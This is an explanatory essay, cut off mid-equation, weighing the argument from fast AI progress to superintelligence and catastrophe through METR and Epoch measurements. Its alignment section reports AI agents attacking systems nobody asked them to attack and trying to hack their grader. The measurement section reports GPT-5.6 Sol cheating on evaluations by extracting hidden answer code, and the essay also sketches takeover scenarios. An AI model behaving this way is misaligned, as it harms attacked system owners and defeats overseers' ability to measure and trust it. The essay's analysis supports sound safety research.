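# Will AI progress outpace human response? The argument from fast progress to superintelligence to catastrophe

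## The argument, its steps and its terms

The argument from fast progress to catastrophe goes as follows. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are getting better very quickly. If that continues, they will before long outdo the best people at nearly every kind of thinking, including the thinking that goes into building AI. Such systems could do irreversible damage if their aims differed from people's, so someone would have to notice the difference and correct it early. But laws, institutions and human researchers move much more slowly than the technology, so the correction will probably come too late.

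Parts of this argument date from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. The current version relies more on the observed speed of AI progress. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Zvi Mowshowitz gave a starker forecast in November in *AI #195* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI. He wrote that superintelligent AI researchers, or AIs able to overthrow governments, might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but also that they might not.

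Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. AI capability is rising fast.
2. It will go on rising, or accelerate, until there is superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence would bring catastrophe unless humans correct it in time.
4. Humans will be too slow to correct it.

Therefore, catastrophe is likely.

These lines need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can measure whether capability is rising fast. The claim that it will reach superintelligence is a forecast. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the claim about what one would do has to rest on theory and on the behaviour of weaker systems. The claim that humans will be too slow compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of human response, which depends on what people decide to do.

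The conclusion depends on all four premises, so doubts about them compound. Suppose someone is certain that progress is fast and gives each remaining premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, barely more likely than not. At 95 percent each the result is 86 percent, and at 60 percent each it is 22 percent. Two people can therefore think every premise is more likely than not and still disagree widely about the chance that all four hold. Rejecting a premise removes only this reason for expecting catastrophe, since AI could do terrible harm in some other way. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) advise readers to take such arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof.

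### The basic terms

Superintelligence means an AI system that substantially surpasses the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Stockfish, the leading chess program, beats any human player but does not qualify, because it only plays chess. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades. Its statement *The Problem* proposes picturing a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. At that speed, they would do about two hundred years' worth of thinking in a week. MIRI grants that they would not necessarily invent things ten thousand times faster, because tests and experiments take time however quickly the experimenter thinks.

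Some writers set a much higher bar for superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers has considered a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The difference matters because AI could surpass the best human scientists and then stop improving long before it reached anything like Chalmers's machine. The definition does not require consciousness, or a single quantity called intelligence. Bales and colleagues point out that the argument about danger depends on high capability at tasks that are useful for gaining power.

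Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing their own more capable successors, but usage varies on how much of the work the AI must do. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term even when humans still do almost all of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it only for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. To avoid confusion, the case where no human contribution is needed can be called "full recursive self-improvement".

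One of Anthropic's routine tests is an example of the partial kind. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But people chose the goal and the measure of success, and Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world gain in training speed. This result falls far short of an intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating growth in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected to commentators who go straight from one to the other. He argues that companies can delegate tasks to AI without automating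 the whole research process, and that they can automate a great deal without making progress any faster.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. A standard example of misalignment comes from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted a system that would win races, but they rewarded it for the points it collected along the way. It learned to steer the boat in circles, picking up points indefinitely instead of racing. Nothing was at stake in that case, but the harm from misalignment depends on what the system can do. This is why Amodei takes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the AI company Hugging Face so seriously. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. No one was hurt and the economic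 damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities.

Catastrophe in the argument's conclusion means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. MIRI describes a scenario in which a superintelligence with no hostility to people builds self-replicating machinery so quickly that the waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within months. In Amodei's near-term scenario, a swarm of agents takes over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and does perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That disaster would fall short of catastrophe in this sense, because people would still be around to deal with it.

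Evidence that AI could cause serious harm is far from enough to show that it could cause an existential catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes growing agreement that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of one. Definitions of catastrophe also vary, so they need checking before comparing anyone's probabilities. Bales and colleagues, for instance, count "globally devastating harm" as catastrophic even if humanity survives and recovers.

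### Fast, accelerating, and without a nearby ceiling

People discussing the pace of AI often conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: that progress is fast, that it is accelerating, and that it is not near a limit.

One sign of fast progress is the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours. These figures are called time horizons. They measure how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

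Acceleration is harder to define. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially, but Thorstad explains that whether this growth is accelerating depends on how one measures the rate. The absolute rate rises, since going from four hours to eight is a bigger step than going from one to two, but the relative rate stays constant because every step is a doubling. Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that the doubling time itself is getting shorter, with the time horizon now doubling about every four months instead of about every seven. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year and by 35 in three years, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 8 in a year and by 512 in three.

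A second sign of acceleration comes with more caveats. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) describes a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The report estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by about as much as they previously would have in two. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

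None of this directly shows how high the ceiling is. Thorstad uses world population to show that growth can be rapid, and even accelerate, and still level off at a modest level. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of the century its growth looked exponential or even hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth would reach infinity at a definite date, which one famous 1960 model put at 2026. In 2019, the United Nations instead projected that population would flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100.

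Anthropic allows that its curves for AI may also turn out to be S-curves, which climb steeply and then level off. More computing power and data might not produce good research judgment, or chips and electricity could run short. The company thinks this unlikely because no capability it can measure has yet stopped following the curve. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an S-curve looks much like an exponential until it starts to level off.

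MIRI has separate reasons for claiming that there is no ceiling at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. Such facts make a good case that machines well beyond human ability are possible, but they are little evidence of whether present methods lead there, or when. Ord adds that growth in AI capability will surely stop somewhere, but might stop many orders of magnitude above where it started. A ceiling therefore undermines the argument only if it lies below superintelligence.

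To get from today's systems to superintelligence, the argument needs there to be no ceiling in between. It does not strictly need acceleration, because steady growth would also get there, only later. Acceleration supports the premise about human slowness, because it shortens the time people have to react.

### Two routes to the conclusion

The four premises describe a route to catastrophe through superintelligence. The danger comes from the system's capabilities, so reaching superintelligence slowly would not necessarily make it safe. If nobody knew how to align such a system, a decade's warning would help only to the extent that people used it to learn how, or to stop.

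The other route requires only change that comes faster than institutions can handle, not superintelligence. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. The essay argues that in the several years the US Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

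This is already happening on a small scale in software security. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Finding flaws had been the slow part of cyber defence, but according to Anthropic, the slow part is now patching them. Although the model is not a superintelligence, it found more flaws than the people who maintain the software could deal with.

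This route needs only weaker premises but supports a weaker conclusion. On its own, a gap between technology and institutions leads to things like unpatched software, sudden unemployment or a surprise seizure of power by some government. Further steps are needed to reach extinction or a permanent loss of control. Thorstad sets out what proponents would have to show if they dropped the premise that intelligence will grow explosively. They would need to explain how AI systems could come to dominate the world when rivals and governments had time to respond, and how mundane abilities such as hacking, fundraising and persuasion add up to the power to destroy humanity. If the danger were also further off, they would need to explain why anyone should act on it today.

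Bales and colleagues suggest two mechanisms that might supply some of those steps. Copying software is cheap, so capable AI systems could become very numerous and acquire collective power that none of them has alone. People might also hand power over voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when a military gives them control of its drones. Neither mechanism requires a superintelligent system, but in both cases the argument still needs a reason why people could not take the power back.

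So evidence for one route may not be evidence for the other. The slowness of Congress doesn't show that superintelligence is coming, and if AI progress stopped just short of superintelligence, the problem of slow institutions would remain. But recursive self-improvement plays a part in both routes. Ord expects it to speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. It could also make each new model a bigger jump from the last, which would leave society little chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems.

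### Where the main positions stand

MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, regards the danger as real but rejects the picture of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, and that its effects will spread over decades while people and organisations stay in control. Thorstad argues that nobody has adequately supported the growth assumptions behind the argument for an intelligence explosion.

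Thorstad rejects the premise that growth will continue until there is superintelligence, at least in its explosive form. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it too, because they consider superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive it, and they also deny that society will lack the time to adapt. They do not think AI is trivial, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they insist that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Amodei mostly disputes the premise about human slowness, which he thinks companies and governments can do something about. MIRI comes closest to accepting the whole argument, but accepts it only on the condition that governments do not step in aggressively, in which case it puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent. It calls for a worldwide halt because it thinks a halt would work.

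The camps are closer on regulation than on forecasts. Narayanan expects a human bottleneck to remain even when AI can do every well-specified task. But he grants that humans could lose control through full recursive self-improvement, and he calls it a better target for regulation than superintelligence. Amodei's outline for legislation includes speed limits meant to prevent such self-improvement.

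## What measurements of AI progress show

The argument's first premise, that AI capability is rising fast, rests largely on two measures. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, and the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score. Both measures have risen for years and began rising faster in 2024. What these trends show about capability depends on how METR and Epoch calculate the measures.

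### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a set of 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a certain kind of file by its name, take people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. The longest tasks take around 30 hours. A computer scores all of them.

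METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the models. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. A single slow attempt distorts the geometric mean less than it would an ordinary average. If one person took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

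METR then gives a model the same tasks, six times each, with software that lets it use a computer. Models tend to do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results. In a technical note, METR (2026) gives the mathematics. If a task takes people a time t, the model's predicted chance of success p is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit each model's results. The time horizon is h, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. If a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 1, its predicted success rate is 80 percent on tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20 percent on tasks that take four hours. METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date and works out how long the horizon takes to double.

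METR corrects several misreadings of this result in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of roughly the length of its horizon, about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. METR is interested in work like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

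### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The researchers suspected that the trend had sped up in 2024, but they had only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026.

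In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. After adding more models in February, it estimated the horizon's doubling time at about four months for models released from 2023 on. *AGI Progress Journal*, a blog that tracks METR's figures, lists the official estimate as 122.6 days, with an uncertainty range of about 100 to 149 days. On 20 November 2026 METR shortened its estimate again, to about 3.6 months, a rate at which the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

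These figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods and different tasks. The seven-month figure is an average over six years, while the four-month figure leaves out everything before 2023. METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019 was still about six months in February 2026. The tasks also changed between estimates, and METR (2026) acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. There is good evidence that the horizon has grown faster since about 2024. The drop from four months to 3.6 is much weaker evidence of a further speed-up, because 3.6 months (about 110 days) is well inside the uncertainty range of the earlier estimate.

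### Tasks that need judgment

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, aimed to measure abilities that matter for AI research and development. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. The exponential trend continued on the longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. That figure is rough because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

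The open-ended tasks address a suspicion that the trend covers only one kind of work. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds. This works best where a computer can check the answer immediately. Nobody can check that quickly whether a researcher has picked a good question to study, and a system that automated AI research would have to make many such choices.

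In one of these tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. They rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Even so, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised and welcomed the move toward more creative tests.

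The models have clearly improved at designing evaluations, but nobody can yet say how fast their judgment in general is improving. METR has only a few tasks that test judgment, and these have no obvious equivalent of task length to plot. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The doubling time of 3.6 months describes work that a computer can check, so it would be a mistake to assume the same pace for other work.

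### One score from many tests

Epoch AI does not time people at all. It collects models' scores on many existing benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, and looks for the numbers that best explain them. Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D, and a number α for how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The equation, which Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, discusses in a long essay on measuring AI, is

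score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. On a benchmark with an α of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, a model two units above it scores 88 percent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 percent. Epoch has only the scores, so it estimates the values of C, D and α that best fit all of them. This makes it possible to compare even two models that never took the same test, as long as the benchmarks overlap enough in the models they cover.

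The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary. Epoch currently sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. The 15 percent difference between their current scores therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable. The scores are also uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at the end of 2025, at 154, but its range of 151.5 to 158.4 overlapped with those of its closest rivals.

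Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024. It also found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Around then, companies were starting to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to put more effort into reinforcement learning. These developments are a plausible cause of a real acceleration, and two different methods of measuring progress both detected one, at dates within six months of each other.

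### Whether the tasks resemble real work

The most common criticism of METR's graph, which METR largely accepts, is that its tasks are unlike real jobs. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. METR later found that models performed substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

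This could mean that the graph overstates what models can do today but still shows the right rate of improvement. Kwa and colleagues tested that possibility by rating their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the others. The researchers also gave models a few programming jobs from METR's own projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these jobs as the code's maintainers, and the models' results were consistent with their time horizons when job length was measured by the contractors' times. A one-hour horizon may therefore mean an hour's work for a newcomer but only 3 to 12 minutes' work for someone who knows the project.

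Recent data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected from METR's graph. At an 80 percent success rate, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Faisal gives the real horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

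Several problems make these ratios less reliable. Naam estimated the expected horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index instead of taking them from METR's tests. Employees also know their own projects, so some of the gap may be the difference METR found between contractors and maintainers. Impossible tasks also make a high success rate harder to reach. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Finally, METR (2026) warns that its 80 percent horizons are not independent of its 50 percent ones. Because METR fits a single curve to all the results, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon.

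None of this refutes Naam's other finding, that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's graph would predict. Employees' familiarity with their projects would explain why the gap is large, but not obviously why it is growing. If it keeps growing, METR's graph gives the wrong speed of progress on real work as well as the wrong level. A few months of data from one company is too little to settle this, though it is the most direct evidence so far.

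High scores on Epoch's index do not guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Few human timings and saturated tests

METR has few measurements of people doing long tasks. Its January 2026 set includes 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The measured times come only from people who succeeded, and in the original study, nearly half of the attempts at tasks longer than a minute or so failed.

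METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested how the results change when those times are treated as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

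If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the number of months between doublings stays the same. Only an error that varies with the length of the task can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler notes that such an error would arise if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which METR could rule out only by releasing more data. Their times would be shorter than a typical expert's, so METR would be understating the horizons of the newest models, and progress would be even faster than its graph shows.

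Models are also becoming too capable for the tests to measure reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that the uncertainty range around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests included only 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Cotra noted that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

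When a handful of tasks decides the result, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March 2026, METR lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent after correcting a statistical mistake. Cheating by models is harder to correct for. When METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts.

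Saturated tests make it hard to say how good the best models are. But the tests saturated because the models improved, so saturation is poor evidence that progress has slowed. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but seven weeks later considered that forecast much too conservative. The longer tasks in the November update support the revision, though there are doubts about the estimates of how long those tasks take humans.

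### Does "twice as capable" mean anything?

Some critics object to the curve that METR fits. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve, which turns a steady rise in the share of tasks solved into an exponential rise in the time horizon. One commenter on the post replied that many other curves also fit the data and produce an exponential trend. That answers the objection to the logistic curve, but it leaves open whether an exponential rise in the time horizon is an exponential rise in capability.

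Lewis argues that nobody can tell whether AI progress is accelerating, because AI capability has no scale with equal units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature wherever it starts, so it makes sense to ask whether one room is warming faster than another. On a maths test, by contrast, someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50 percent better. Test results can show which of two models is ahead, but without equal units they can't show that this year's gain is larger than last year's.

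On this view, the two best-known graphs of AI progress show essentially the same thing. Epoch's index rises in roughly a straight line while METR's horizon curves upward, but METR's horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on its tasks. A graph of the total score would look much less dramatic. The size of a unit on Epoch's index depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Lewis accepts that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same, but the spacing between models would still be an assumption.

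News reports often don't distinguish between the length of tasks AI can complete and how good AI is overall. In *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), for instance, Coast FM took METR's graph to mean that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, when the graph shows the length of the tasks doubling.

Claude 3 Opus managed four minutes. Opus 4.5 reached five hours about 21 months later, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours only two and a half months after that. In hours, Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, since it added seven hours to the previous five. Lewis takes this as a sign that hours are a strange unit for capability. In doublings, Opus 4.6 was a modest step of about 1.3, compared with about 6.2 between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4.5.

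Successive doublings of a time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

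How much progress sped up with Opus 4.6 depends on the unit used to measure the same results. It sped up about twelvefold in hours gained per month, but about 1.7-fold in doublings per month. If the doublings between 2 and 30 minutes count for almost nothing, as Fithian's analysis suggests, the speedup was about threefold. On a scale where later doublings counted for much less than earlier ones, progress would even have slowed. The measurement is also uncertain. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was near the bottom of its range, at 5.3 hours, the model barely improved on Opus 4.5.

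Lewis's argument does not affect the ranking of the models. Opus 4.5 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus on any sensible scale. Nor does it affect statements about tasks, such as that the checkable software tasks the best models can do about half the time have grown in length from minutes to roughly a working week in less than three years. Even "the doubling time has shortened" is meaningful if it is about task length. But the measurements cannot support the further claim that capability itself doubles every few months or is accelerating.

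The choice of scale does not easily explain the abrupt acceleration in both measures in 2024, because smoothly stretching a scale bends a straight line gradually, without creating a sharp corner. Lewis suspects that the tests may be responsible. People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so a change in the benchmarks could look like a change in the models and affect both measures at once.

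Fithian's result suggests another possible distortion in METR's data. Claude's horizon grew from about four minutes in early 2024 to about 50 minutes in February 2025, crossing most of the range where extra length adds little difficulty. This may explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but not the later growth, which all happened above that range. The horizon grew from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week by November 2026, which took between five and six doublings in 21 months, or one about every 3.8 months.

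The premise that humans respond slowly doesn't require a scale of capability, because it depends on how many months people have between one dangerous ability and the next. Dates when models gain particular abilities would therefore be more useful for assessing it than a capability curve. One of the most important would be the date when models can judge which research is worth doing, but METR has fewer tasks for that ability than for any other.

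## Whether a trend line can establish that superintelligence is coming

The simplest way to argue from fast progress to superintelligence is to extend METR's trend line and see when it gets high enough. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

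### From a working week to a working year

A full-time job takes up about 2,000 hours a year. Suppose the target is a time horizon of that length. If the horizon starts at H hours and doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log₂(2,000 / H)

In May 2026, METR considered 16 hours the longest horizon it could measure reliably. A 2,000-hour horizon is 125 times as long, or almost exactly seven doublings away. That would take 25 months at METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, and 49 months at the original pace of seven months.

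The November update by Kinniment and colleagues gives a later starting point. If the best models can now do tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, as Faisal reports, the horizon has to grow 50-fold to reach a working year. That is 5.6 doublings, which take 20 months at the fast pace and 40 at the slow one. Counting from November 2026, the line gets there in the summer of 2028 or in early 2030.

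The 40-hour figure is rough, but this matters less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure might be anywhere from 17 hours to 92. The wait for a 2,000-hour horizon would then be:

| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
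|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 25 months | 48 months |
| 40 hours | 20 months | 40 months |
| 92 hours | 16 months | 31 months |

At the fast pace, going from one end of the range of starting points to the other moves the date by only nine months. Switching to the slow pace delays it by 15 to 23 months. An error in the starting point adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, here about 1.2, while an error in the doubling time affects every doubling still to come. For this reason, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. In its example, the difference between a true horizon of 12 hours and one of 16 is about six weeks.

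Naam found a 33-fold gap between METR's graph and real work inside OpenAI. That is about five doublings, so real work would be only a year and a half behind if it improved at METR's pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly. Naam's figures put that horizon at about 12 minutes (at an 80 percent success rate), which is a little over 13 doublings short of a working year. Those doublings would take about four years at the fast pace, almost eight at the slow one, and more than 13 if the horizon doubles only once a year.

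The pace could also change. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to the old seven-month pace in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base and would have to slow down once it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets. If the horizon keeps its present pace for another year and then doubles every seven months, it will reach a working year in 28 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it will do so in 16 months. But that second assumption also implies an infinite horizon after 36 months, which is a good reason not to extrapolate very far from it.

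So far, forecasts based on the trend have tended to underestimate progress. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. At the current pace, the horizon will reach a working month by the summer of 2027, in less than half that time. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, and models had reached roughly 40 by November. METR's estimates also haven't shown the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted. Extending the line by a year has therefore been a decent but conservative guide to METR's next measurements.

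### No height on the graph corresponds to superintelligence

If the line did reach 2,000 hours in 2028, METR would have found a model that completes about half of the checkable software tasks that take a skilled professional a year. Such a model could transform the software industry, but it would not have to be a superintelligence. METR tests models mostly on software and compares them with competent professionals, not with the best people in each field. And a model that finishes a task half the time has not surpassed the people who can do it.

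Extending the trend line does not solve this, because its axis measures tasks by how many hours people take to finish them. A superintelligence would stand out by doing work that people cannot do however long they take, and that work has no place on the axis. Long tasks are also hard to measure, because METR would have to pay someone for a year to time them on a year-long task.

An argument from the trend to superintelligence therefore needs more premises. The trend has to continue for long enough, and the length of the checkable tasks that AI can complete has to be a good guide to its general ability. The abilities that METR hardly measures also have to improve, including the judgment that its few open-ended tasks test. If they don't, the trend line could keep rising while AI became excellent at programming but remained poor at judging what to program.

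*METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: models could max out METR's and Epoch's tests without reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), the fast pace is temporary, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. AGI usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, a lower bar than superintelligence. The piece leans towards short timelines, with a median of three years, but the graph alone does not rule out the other two possibilities.

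Some of the people most worried about superintelligence do not use trend lines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known book-length case for expecting extinction. The book's website has a page called *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, and their answer is no. They accept that extending a steady line by a year or two often works, but they object that nobody knows which height of the line corresponds to which real-world ability.

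Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. It falls smoothly as models grow, so engineers can forecast it well. But nobody could tell how well a model with a given perplexity would play chess without building it and having it play. In the same way, they write, nobody knows where on the graph to put the point at which an AI "has the ability to kill everyone". They add that a better algorithm can make the graph irrelevant by producing the same ability with much less computing power.

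Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is conditional, as their book's title suggests. It requires that superintelligence be possible and that someone build it before anyone knows how to align it, but not that this happen by a particular date. If METR's trend line flattened next year, they could say that the danger had been postponed. Showing that the graph is a poor guide to superintelligence therefore doesn't answer their argument. But without a date, the premise that humans will respond too slowly is much harder to defend, because people could do far more with thirty years' warning than with two.

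### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

The standard objection to extending the line at all is that exponential growth has to stop. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) put it this way in July 2025: nothing in a finite system grows exponentially forever, and there was no guarantee that AI would do so even in the near future. The alternative is usually an S-curve, and the mathematics shows why the two are so hard to tell apart. A common S-curve for the horizon H at time t is

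H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and m is the date when the horizon reaches half its ceiling. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 next to it hardly matters. The formula then reduces to

H(t) ≈ K e^(−rm) × e^(rt)

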